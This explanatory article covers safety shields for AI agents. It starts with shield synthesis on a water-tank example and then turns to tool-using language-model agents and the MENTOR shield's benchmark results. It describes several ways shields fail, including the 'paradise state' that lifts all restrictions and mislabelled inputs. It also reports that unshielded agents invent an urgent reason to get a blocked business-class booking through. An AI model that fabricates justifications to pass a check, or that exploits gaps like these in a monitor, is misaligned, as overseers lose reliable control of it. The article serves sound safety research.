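# Why safety shields are hard to build for AI agents that act through text and tools

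## How a shield is built and what its proof assumes

A shield is a program that sits between a decision-making system and its surroundings and blocks any action that might leave the system unable to keep a given rule. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule, written in a formal language, and a finite model of how the surroundings behave. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are controllers that continuously take in inputs and issue outputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to machine learning. Researchers have since tried shields on computer games and, more recently, on robots and self-driving cars.

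Shields are appealing because the proof of safety doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. A shield needs only the proposed action and a few facts about the situation, so the proof holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody understands. Language models that write text and operate software are such networks, so it is natural to want shields for them. But the proof does depend on the model of the agent's surroundings. How much it depends on that model is easiest to see in a much simpler case, a water tank.

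### The agent, the environment and the rule

Shields for learning systems were developed around reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. It also has a reward function that assigns a number to every step. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state.

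Learning by trial and error is a problem when some errors are unacceptable. A designer can attach a large penalty to crashing, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty, and even a fully trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues left the learning algorithm unchanged and put a shield around it.

Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second. It flows in only when the inflow valve is open, at between 1 and 2 litres per second. Each second, the agent decides whether the valve should be open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent's job is to learn to keep that consumption low. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least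 three seconds.

A specification is the formal version of such rules. Alshiekh and colleagues write theirs in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G means "at every moment from now on", X "at the next moment", F "at some later moment", and U "until". The limits on the water are then

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100)$$

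and half of the valve rule is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big).$$

One half of the formula means that whenever the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it is also closed two and three seconds from now. The other half is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped.

All four conditions are safety specifications. A specification is a safety specification if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the tank has overflowed, for example, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because however long the drone has taken, it might still arrive. Shields that block actions suit safety specifications because every violation occurs at a definite moment, so there is also a definite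 moment by which the shield should have stepped in.

Software can translate any LTL safety specification into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one step at a time and moves to an error state as soon as the history violates the specification. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve has been open or closed for one second, two seconds, or at least three. Switching the valve after only one or two seconds leads to the error state. A water level below 1 litre or above 99 also leads there, and these bounds leave a small margin inside the tank's physical limits.

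### The finite model

An observer function $f$ maps each state of the MDP to a label that keeps only the safety-relevant facts. For the tank, the label is the water level in one-litre bands, which leaves out anything that affects only the energy bill. The shield uses these labels instead of the full states, so it can stay small even when the agent's own problem is large.

The other ingredient is the abstraction, a second automaton that reads the same pairs of label and action as the first but describes the water's behaviour rather than the rule. In the 2018 conference version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues draw it with 100 ordinary states, one for each litre band. The flow rates determine its transitions. In one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. Any other change sends the abstraction to its own error state, which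 represents impossible changes.

Alshiekh and colleagues require only that no sequence the real environment can produce drives the abstraction into that error state. The abstraction may also allow sequences that never occur in practice, and it ignores probabilities, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. If it allows too much, say an inflow of up to 5 litres per second, the shield blocks actions that were safe, but if it allows too little, the proof no longer applies to the real tank.

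### The game and its winning region

The two automata define a game on a finite graph. Each game state pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. In every turn, the environment supplies the next label, the agent responds with an action, and both automata move. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state. The game treats the environment as an opponent because the agent must be safe for every sequence of labels that the abstraction allows.

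Combining six valve states with 100 one-litre bands gives 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the losing pairs into one state and all the pairs in which the abstraction has failed into another, which gives a game with 602 states.

The winning region, $W$, is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), explains a standard algorithm that finds $W$ by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of losing states and repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set. When there are no more states to add, the states outside the set make up $W$. The running time is linear in the size of the graph. The review gives the example of a drone on a grid where wind can push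 it diagonally. A cell beside a building is lost if the wind can carry the drone into the wall whichever way it steers. Cells from which the wind can force the drone into that cell are then lost too, and so on outwards.

The shield itself is now almost an afterthought. In game state $g$, with label $l$ just observed, it permits the actions

$$\{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}$$

where $\delta$ is the rule by which the game moves. At run time this amounts to tracking one game state and looking up a list.

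### Why the shield has to look ahead

Most of the tank's 602 states are winning. The ones that are not show what the backward computation is for.

Suppose the level is 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent wants to open it. Opening it breaks no rule at that moment. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the level is 96 after one second and 98 after two, both of which are allowed. But the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so the level then reaches 100. A checker that tested each action only against the present state would allow every action until the third second, when closing the valve would break the timing rule and leaving it open would break the level limit. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second raises 93 to 99, the highest level the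 automaton accepts.

The shield also has to restrict the agent near the bottom of the tank. Suppose the level is between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open for at least three seconds, so the timing rule would let the agent close it. Once closed, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away, leaving less than 1. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The outflow might be zero for those three seconds, in which case closing the valve would be harmless. But the abstraction allows both outcomes and doesn't determine which will occur, so the shield has to guard against the bad one.

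Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before any instrument could register a fall. Acting this early distinguishes a shield from a simple filter on forbidden actions, and it requires a model of the consequences of actions.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding ("preemptive" in the 2017 paper), the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-shielding ("post-posed"), the shield checks the agent's choice and replaces any action that isn't permitted with a safe one. The replacement can be any safe action, but if the agent ranks several actions, the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one and goes outside the ranking only if none of the ranked actions is safe.

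Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but the agent's software must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works on an agent whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If post-shielding is used during training, the designer must decide which action gets the reward when the agent chooses "open" and the shield executes "close" instead. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either penalising the blocked choice or giving it the reward earned by its replacement. Under either scheme, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

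### What the proof establishes, and on what conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. The first is correctness, which means that whatever the learner does, every sequence the environment, shield and learner can produce together satisfies the specification, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. In the proof, the game starts in the winning region, and every permitted action leads to another state in the region. By definition, each state in the region has a permitted action for every label that could come next. Play therefore never leaves the region or gets stuck, and the rule automaton cannot reach its error state unless the abstraction has reached its own error state first.

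The second property is minimal interference, which means the shield blocks an action only when it has to. For any blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct another MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, no matter how the agent behaves afterwards. The shield cannot rule out that it is in that other MDP. Without some such property, correctness would be easy to achieve. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that a shield that permits only halting can always be certified but is useless. But interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, so a shield built on a crude abstraction can be provably as lenient as possible and still be very frustrating to work with.

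The paper lists three assumptions: the environment behaves as an MDP, someone has constructed a valid abstraction of it, and the learner can take the shield's state as part of its input. The third is needed only for the separate claim that learning still converges. The definitions also require that the labels reaching the shield are the true values of $f$, that every action passes through the shield, and that the starting state is winning. The last condition is needed because no shield can be computed where no safe action exists. For that case, the review by Könighofer and colleagues offers only the practical advice to relax the requirement if possible.

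The experiments in both versions of the paper meet all of these assumptions. Shields for a robot on a grid, a simulated car circling a block, the water tank and a Pac-Man-like maze each took seconds to compute. The shielded agents broke no rules, and in most cases they also learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent saw only pixels, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator's memory. This is a fair way to test whether a shield harms learning, but it gives no evidence about how often abstractions or labels are right outside a simulator, which the experiments were not meant to test.

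The 2017 paper says the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model, and argues that this need is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as a strong assumption that most shielding methods make.

Size is a further obstacle. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, observe that the computation needed to analyse every state and action in advance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They instead analyse, at run time, only the states that the agent could reach soon. This shortens the computation but still requires a model. By 2025 the best tools handled environments with billions of states, according to the review. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use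 Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that plugs shields into ordinary training code. They describe writing the model as the requirement that remains once this engineering is done.

### What happens when reality leaves the model

One detail of the game decides how much the proof is worth outside the laboratory. The set of safe game states contains every state in which the rule automaton is in order. It also contains every state in which the *abstraction* has reached its error state, whatever has become of the rule. In symbols, with $Q$ and $Q_M$ for the states of the rule automaton and the abstraction, and $F$ and $F_M$ for their non-error states,

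$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins regardless of what follows. Alshiekh and colleagues call the merged state for these cases the "paradise state".

The construction requires the agent to be safe only in environments that conform to the abstraction. Without this restriction, the environment player could pour 50 litres into the tank in one second, every state would be losing, and no shield would exist.

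Suppose a fitting on the tank breaks and the open valve lets in 3 litres per second. At 90 litres the shield permits opening the valve, which is correct under the model. A second later the level is 93, a jump that the abstraction excludes, so the game moves to the paradise state. Every action from there leads back to a winning state, so the shield permits every action. It therefore stops restricting actions at the first sign of a fault, while the tank is filling faster than planned. An engineer should add an alarm at this point, since reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction is wrong. But the alarm would be an addition to the construction, and the theorem doesn't cover what should happen next.

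That fault was detectable because it showed up in the labels. If the gauge instead sticks at 50 litres, its readings never contradict the abstraction. With the valve open, 1 litre in and 1 litre out cancel, and with the valve closed, perhaps nobody is drawing water. The game therefore never reaches the paradise state, the shield keeps permitting the valve to stay open, and the tank overflows while every step of the recorded history satisfies the specification. Labels can also be wrong when a learned classifier supplies them. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 review that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

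### Shields that tolerate some risk

Often no strategy is safe against every possibility. A drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft, for example, would have to stay on the ground. A probabilistic shield keeps the MDP's probabilities and compares risk with a threshold $\delta$. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as the chance of a violation within $h$ steps if the agent takes $a$ and then behaves as safely as it can: $\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\min}(s', h-1)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most $\delta$, or the least risky action if there is none. Because the threshold applies afresh at every step, the total risk can exceed $\delta$. The 2025 review gives a chain of four decisions, each between a harmless action and one that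 ends in disaster with probability 0.1. With $\delta = 0.1$, the shield permits the dangerous action every time, because the risk calculation assumes the agent will act safely from then on. An agent that chooses the dangerous action at every step meets disaster with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even in a very small environment, any shield that holds every agent to an overall risk limit must sometimes interfere with an agent that would have stayed within the limit on its own.

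### An agent that acts through text and tools

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing tool calls and reading the results. A tool call is a named operation with arguments, such as sending an email or running a command, that ordinary software executes. The transcript is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the task, including its instructions, its calls and their results.

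Such an agent might answer customers of an online shop, who write to it in ordinary language. The agent can look up an order by number, send an email with any text to any address, refund all or part of an order, and run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system of the shop's server. The shop forbids refunds before customers have proved who they are and forbids sharing one customer's details with anybody else. It also wants a confirmation email to go out within three tool calls of any refund.

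The refund rule is as easy to write in LTL as the valve rule: either no refund ever occurs, or no refund occurs until authentication. The confirmation rule resembles the tank rule because one action creates a commitment for the next few steps. If the mail server can reject messages, the shield must account for this before allowing the refund, because three rejected emails break the rule and a fourth call can't repair it. A shield that assumes the server may reject every message would block all refunds, just as the tank's shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres. To allow refunds, the shield needs a model in which the server is more dependable, and its guarantee holds only if that model is accurate.

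The tank example had only two actions and one number to watch. In the shop, an email can contain any text, a shell command can do nearly anything the server can do, and the customer can reply however they like. Work on shields for agents like the shop's has begun. *MENTOR* (2026), for example, tracks an agent's tool calls through a game much like the tank's. But the shop's observer function has to determine from a transcript whether the person asking for the money is the person who placed the order, whereas the tank's only had to read a gauge.

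## Reducing text and tool calls to a finite set of states and actions

The water level in the tank is a real number, so the tank also has infinitely many states. Dividing the level into one-litre bands makes them finite and does little harm, because water behaves much the same at 50.2 litres as at 50.7. Text has no such bands, because changing one character can change what a command does. "Refund order 1002" may return a customer's money while "refund order 1003" gives money to a thief.

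For the shop's agent, the transcript is the state, and a tool call with its arguments is the action. The sets of possible states and actions are finite, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write $10^{1000}$ different emails of 200 tokens, and the transcript also contains text from customers, web pages and error messages. No computer can run the backward computation over a set that large.

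### Replacing the transcript with yes-or-no facts

The usual remedy is predicate abstraction. The designer picks a finite list of predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about a transcript $\tau$, and the shield keeps only their values:

$$\alpha(\tau) = (p_1(\tau), \dots, p_n(\tau)).$$

With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ states, however long the transcript grows. Predicates about the proposed call, such as "this call is a refund", likewise group the possible actions into a few kinds.

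The rule that no refund may precede authentication needs just two predicates, one for whether the customer has authenticated and one for whether the call is a refund. Its automaton has three states: before authentication, after authentication, and error. A forty-message argument about a late parcel doesn't change the automaton's state.

Some predicates are easy to evaluate. Ordinary software can check a log to see whether a refund call has succeeded. It can also check whether a customer is authenticated, if authentication goes through a tool that returns "success" or "failure". If customers instead prove who they are by answering questions in the chat, a labeler has to interpret their answers and may misinterpret them.

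The list must include every fact the rule depends on. It must also contain enough information to bound what can happen next. This second requirement, the Markov assumption, is harder to meet.

### Growth

The shop must send a confirmation email after a refund. For each customer, this duty has three possible statuses: no refund yet, email owed, and email sent. Tracking it for 10 customers therefore takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states.

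That is still a small game, but each additional customer triples the number of states. Twenty customers give about 3.5 billion states, roughly the limit of the best tools of 2025. If the designer also records whether each customer has authenticated, 10 customers give $6^{10}$ states, or about 60 million.

The shield could run a separate copy of the three-state game for each customer, tracking 10 positions in a tiny game, as long as the duty to one customer doesn't affect the duty to another. In the shop it does, because the email has a deadline of three tool calls, and a call made for one customer also counts toward the others' deadlines.

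Suppose a mail server may reject any message once but always accepts it on the second try. The agent refunds Ana and, on the next call, Ben. Each email is due within three calls of its refund and may need two tries. The agent emails Ana, and the server rejects the message. Ana's email is now due on the next call, so her game permits only another email to her. Ben's email is due within two calls and may need both, so his game permits only an email to him. No call satisfies both games. A single game covering both customers would have blocked Ben's refund until the server had accepted Ana's email. A daily cap on total refunds also makes the safe actions for one customer depend on the others.

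### Aliasing

Shortening the list of predicates keeps the game small, but then unlike situations end up in the same state. This is aliasing.

Suppose the shop also wants customers to confirm each refund before the agent makes it, and the designer adds the predicate "confirmation obtained". A customer confirms a refund for a 12-dollar mug, and the agent then refunds a 900-dollar laptop from a different order. The shield permits the call because the predicate is true. It cannot distinguish this transcript from one in which the customer confirmed the laptop refund, since the predicate is true in both.

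The proof still holds, because a confirmation did come before the refund, but the formal rule is weaker than the one the shop intended. Resetting the predicate after every refund wouldn't have helped, because the laptop was the first refund. It would also block the second refund when a customer confirms two in one message. The designer needs one predicate per order, which brings the growth back.

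Aliasing also makes predictions unreliable. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield meant to help a simulated lunar lander come down on a helipad. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the abstraction is a flat grid of positions in which each control action moves the lander by one cell. A lander hovering over the pad and one plunging towards it therefore share a state. Anand, Nayak and colleagues say that they could not build a provably correct shield. With a well-chosen setting for how strongly it interferes, the shield they built from the grid landed the craft quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 simulated runs, a respectable result for such a crude model.

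### Tool names, classes of arguments, and constraints

Tool calls, like transcripts, need to be reduced to a finite set. The simplest way is to ignore the arguments and treat the tool's name as the action. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models, has a feature called *Tool Permission Guardrail*. One of its sample rules allows the tool "Bash", the usual command shell on Linux servers, and another allows every tool whose name starts with a GitHub prefix.

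Treating each tool name as a single action works well for rules about the order of events. It fails for email, because the message that tells Ana about her refund and the message that sends her home address to a stranger become the same action. The abstraction has to allow every result that any email could have, so a correct shield must forbid all email. It must then forbid refunds too, since each refund creates a duty to send an email. The designer could instead leave leaks out of the model, but then the proof won't cover them. The shell is even harder to handle, because for nearly every rule the shop has, some shell command can break it.

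A finer method sorts arguments into classes, like the tank's litre bands. An email's recipient, for example, can be classed as the customer in the current conversation, another customer, or anyone else. Software can determine the class exactly by looking up the address in the shop's database, so the shield can block emails to strangers while allowing the confirmation.

To assign the body of the email to a class, a program can search it for the names and addresses of other customers. This will catch copied records but miss an address written backwards or a sentence like "the man two doors down from you bought the same ring". Deciding whether a text reveals another customer's information takes judgement, so it requires a learned labeler.

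Grouping actions into classes fails differently for shell commands. A shield that allows commands by their first word can't let the agent list files with `find` without also letting it delete them. A command with a harmless-sounding name may also run a script that the agent just wrote. Allowing only a short list of complete commands works, but it effectively replaces the shell with a few narrow tools.

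Someone has to draw the boundaries of such classes by hand, but Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) compute them from the rule itself in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. Their logic replaces yes-or-no propositions with statements such as $y > 9$. These come from a theory, meaning a fixed domain such as the whole numbers together with operations on it. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), which uses the same logic, lists arithmetic on whole numbers and on real numbers as popular choices of theory.

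Here is their running example. The environment sets a whole number $x$ at every step and the agent answers with $y$, under the rule

$$G\big((x < 10 \rightarrow X(y > 9)) \wedge (x \ge 10 \rightarrow y \le x)\big).$$

At each step, the environment picks an integer $x$ and the agent responds with an integer $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must exceed 9, and if $x$ is 10 or more, the current $y$ must not exceed $x$. Although there are infinitely many integers, the rule uses only the three comparisons $x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$. The value of $x$ matters only because it determines whether the first comparison is true and which true-or-false combinations of the other two the agent can still produce. Three of the four combinations are possible if $x$ is at least 10, two if $x$ is 9, and a different three if $x$ is 8 or less. The environment therefore has only three distinct moves, and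 ordinary LTL software can solve the resulting game.

At run time, the shield maps the real $x$ to one of the three cases and finds the permitted combinations. If the agent's choice doesn't fit any of them, the shield uses a constraint solver to find a number that does. For the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5, 10, the agent in the example answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The shield changes only the last answer. The previous input of 5 requires a number above 9 and the current input of 10 rules out anything above 10, so the answer must be 10.

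Rodríguez and colleagues also show that merging cases can speed up the computation but makes the shield override some harmless answers. For example, if designers treat every $x$ below 10 like the tightest case, $x = 9$, the shield stays correct but overrides the harmless answer $y = 2$ when $x = 0$. On 13 test specifications, finding an output took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the only earlier method the researchers found for such data.

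The shop could use this for amounts of money. "The refund may not exceed the price of the order minus earlier refunds" is a rule about numbers, so it needs no price bands. The guarantee holds only if the theory lets a solver always settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, this holds?"

A shield can be built even when the sets of states and actions are infinite. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) shields a neural network that balances a pendulum, where the angle, speed and force can each take any value in a range. The method first finds a simple program that keeps the pendulum up by setting the force to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the speed. A solver then looks for a polynomial $E$ that is positive in every fallen state, is at most zero in every starting state, and never increases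 from one step to the next under that program. The program can therefore never take the pendulum out of the region where $E$ is at most zero. The shield lets the network act when its action would keep the pendulum in that region, and uses the program's action otherwise.

All of this depends on an equation that gives the next angle and speed for any force, and there is no such equation connecting the words of an email to what its reader learns. Solvers can check whether an email's body is under 500 characters or contains the order number, but none of their theories of text can express "reveals nothing about other customers" as a formula. Solvers can also constrain the text of a shell command, but the shop's rules are about what the command does.

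### What a shell command will do

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a given script will delete the order database. For any program $P$, we could write a script that first runs $P$ on a sealed copy of the server, where it can't affect the real one, and then deletes the real order database. This script deletes the database if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

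The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every script, but not one that blocks any script it can't show to be safe. Such a checker can be perfectly safe and still allow a command that lists a folder, but it will always block some harmless scripts. The theorem also applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory and time. On a real server with a time limit, one could run the script on an exact copy of the server and watch what happens, but the copy would have to match everything the script touches, including other companies' servers. And when a command downloads code and runs it, the code isn't available to check beforehand.

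### How MENTOR builds a shield from a manual

Developers can still shield agents whose tools take short, structured arguments. *MENTOR*, published in October 2026 by Ashwani Anand and three co-authors, does this with rules from the manuals that companies write for their staff. In the paper's main example, an employee asks the agent to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full.

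A strong language model, Claude Opus 5, translates the manual into formal rules in several steps. It does this once, and every later task uses the same rules. Rules about order and duties become LTL formulas, and rules about values become constraints for a solver. Each rule keeps a link to the sentence it came from. The distance rule becomes $G(q \rightarrow O\,p)$, where $q$ is a booking, $p$ is a distance check for the same route, and $O$ means "now or at some earlier moment".

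The phrase "for the same route" addresses aliasing. Every predicate has a parameter for the thing it concerns, such as a route or an order, and the shield applies the rules separately to each one. In the shop example, "confirmation obtained" would become "confirmation obtained for order 1002". The software tells things apart by comparing their names as text, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces, so "NYC" and "New York" would count as two cities unless the specification says how to reconcile them.

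Because each task ends, MENTOR uses a version of LTL for finite sequences. The shield can then enforce a duty such as "the agent eventually books the trip" by refusing the agent's "done" call until the trip is booked. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) explains that a winning strategy in this setting reaches a point where the rule holds and then stops.

The LTL rules yield a finite game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks the outcome. The software uses this game to compute a strategy template, a method that Anand and colleagues also used for the lunar lander. For each game state, the template lists the unsafe calls, which the agent must never make, and the progressing calls, which it must eventually make if it keeps returning to that state. Because the template doesn't prescribe a single course of action, it covers infinitely many acceptable ways of doing the task.

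The template covers only tools, not their arguments, so the Z3 solver checks the arguments against the constraints and the recorded history. Before the distance check, the unsafe calls are booking a train, booking a flight and declaring the task done. If the check shows a long distance, booking a flight becomes the progressing call. If the agent asks for business class without an urgent reason, the solver finds a constraint violation and produces the nearest acceptable call, the same flight in economy.

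The employee's request and some tools' replies are still free text. A second language model, the labeler, turns the request into a structured record with the origin, the destination, the class and "urgent: false". It also assigns each free-text reply at most one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list fixed in advance. Everything after that step is deterministic.

The shield can intervene in two ways. The prompt shield replaces the blocked call's result with a message containing the sentence from the manual and a suggested call. The token shield acts while the agent is still writing the call. It gives zero probability to words that could only lead to an unsafe call and raises the probability of words that lead to a progressing call, with a stronger boost the longer the agent delays making one. Because the token shield treats each argument separately, it can let an unsafe combination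 through, so the solver still checks the finished call.

### How well it works

Anand and his co-authors tested the shield on three benchmarks covering eight domains. Four of the domains come from *MANTRA*, a set of compliance tests that software generates from written manuals. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the main measure is the percentage of tasks on which all five runs passed. The table gives this percentage for four openly available models, first without a shield and then with the prompt shield.

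| *MANTRA* domain | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Gemma 4 (E4B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0 → 21 | 28 → 64 | 55 → 77 | 62 → 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (treating patients) | 7 → 9 | 44 → 77 | 42 → 79 | 56 → 65 |
| Retail | 5 → 18 | 16 → 28 | 18 → 25 | 39 → 40 |
| Airline | 34 → 36 | 32 → 57 | 41 → 66 | 50 → 64 |

Standard errors are mostly 5 to 8 points, so several of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the unshielded agents. For example, Qwen3 on Operations scores 28% in one and 45% in the other, so the shield's gain there is either 36 points or 19. The two commercial agents, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, improved by 3 to 27 points. No flagship model served as an agent, and the gains were generally smaller for Qwen3.6, the largest of the four open models.

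The same four researchers built *MANTRA*, and its rules must all be machine-checkable, which suits a shield that needs formal rules. But the largest gains came on AgentOrca, which other researchers built. On its banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% and Gemma 4 from 33% to 80%.

SOP-Bench, the remaining benchmark, ignores the arguments of tool calls when it scores a run. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the runs by unshielded Qwen3 that it scored as successful included a registration whose inputs didn't match what the agent had just looked up, an error that a check on tool names alone can miss. With the prompt shield, none of the successful runs did. The paper keeps SOP-Bench out of its main results because of this scoring.

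On *MANTRA*, the paper compares the prompt shield with three other safeguards. AgentSpec enforces rules written in its own language, Progent has a language model write restrictions during the task, and DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call. The prompt shield had a higher single-run success rate than all three in 14 of 16 combinations of domain and open model. AgentSpec had the highest rate in the other two, both with Qwen3.6 (84% to 79% and 51% to 49%).

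The business-class task shows why the results differ. When the booking tool rejects the request with a message that an urgent reason is required, unshielded agents often invent one. Progent's rules checked only that the class was economy, business or first, so the invented reason passed. AgentSpec blocked the first business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. MENTOR takes the urgency from the employee's original request, so a reason the agent invents has no effect.

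A shield that only sends the agent messages depends on the agent following them. Llama 3.1 often repeated the blocked call. It scored 42% on the patient-treatment tasks with the token shield and 9% with the prompt shield. But on the retail tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 18% with the token shield and 39% with the prompt shield.

### The translator, the labeler and what the shield leaves out

Replacing the translator has a large effect on some tasks. In the paper, when Claude Sonnet wrote the rules instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of Operations tasks on which all three runs passed fell from 64% to 34% for Qwen3 and from 38% to 9% for Llama 3.1. On the retail tasks, the two translators did about equally well.

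A bad labeler can be worse than no shield. On the patient-treatment tasks, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 scored 80 and 79% by the three-run measure when GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, but only 2 to 9% when any of five untuned open models did. Without a shield, the same agents passed all five runs, a stricter test, on 23 to 44% of those tasks, depending on the set of figures used. Presumably a wrong label makes the shield enforce the wrong requirement, so the agent never finishes the task. With a small open model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the agents regained most of the lost performance, scoring 68 and 60%. These scores measure only tasks passed, so they don't show how often a labeler marks a real hazard as safe.

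The paper gives no guarantee that the translation is correct, especially where the manual is ambiguous. On *MANTRA*, the shield also stops refusing "done" after 25 tool calls, so an agent that reaches that limit can finish without completing all its duties.

In the shop, the shield could handle authentication, the order of events and the amount of a refund. For the body of an email or a shell command, its rule language offers tests such as whether the text contains or starts with a given string. MENTOR acts only on tool calls, so it doesn't cover the agent's conversation with customers, and according to the paper it isn't applicable where the agent has to deal with people. If someone asked the shop's agent where Ana lives and the agent answered in the chat, there would be no tool call to block.

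## Modelling how software and people respond to an action

To work out which actions are safe, a shield needs a list of everything that could happen after each one. For the water tank, that list came from the flow rates. The shop's agent sends emails to people, and nobody has a formula for what a person might do after reading one.

Suppose the shop pays some refunds as vouchers, by emailing a code that anyone who has it can spend. The shop's rule is that only the customer who returned the goods may spend it. Ana might spend her voucher herself, but she might also lose her phone or post a screenshot of the email. If the environment model allows these possibilities, sending the email could lead to a violation that no later tool call can prevent, so a correct shield blocks voucher emails to Ana and every other customer.

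The problem extends beyond vouchers. If the model lets readers do anything, then for any email and any rule about what people do, some reader in the model breaks the rule. The agent can then only stop and hand the task to a human.

The designer could instead assume that customers keep their codes to themselves. The shield then permits voucher emails and the proof succeeds, but the proof covers only customers who keep their codes private. If Ana posts a screenshot, the shield can't detect it because the transcript doesn't change. Even if the shield could detect it, the game would move to the paradise state, where the shield blocks nothing.

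The best assumptions are ones that software enforces. For example, a shop can assume that customers may write anything to the agent, but that only the login page can change their address. This requires no insight into customers. A rule about only the agent's own calls, such as no refund before authentication, needs correct labels but no prediction of what customers will do. But the shop also cares where its money and its customers' data end up, which depends on other people.

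### Delays, colleagues and updates

Software is more predictable than customers, but a simple model of it can still be wrong. A mail server may accept a message and report an hour later that it couldn't deliver it. A model in which the server either accepts or rejects each message counts the confirmation email as done once the server accepts it. The designer can add a state for "accepted, but may still bounce". But the model measures time in tool calls, not hours, so the bounce could arrive after any later call, or after the agent has finished the task. If the rule requires delivery within three calls, the shield has to block every refund. If the rule requires only acceptance, the proof holds, but Ana may never get her email.

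Other people use the same systems as the agent. Suppose the agent looks up order 1002 and sees that nobody has refunded it. A colleague then refunds the full price, and a second later the agent does the same. In a model where only the agent can change the order, one can prove that the shop never refunds more than the price, although here it refunds twice the price. A model that lets colleagues act between any two calls is more realistic, but then the agent can never be sure its information is current, so the shield blocks every refund. The solution is to change the refund tool so that it checks the balance and pays in a single step.

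Software also changes. Suppose an update makes the refund tool retry whenever the bank is slow to respond, so that one call can now issue two refunds. Neither a shield computed before the update nor logs collected before it would include that outcome.

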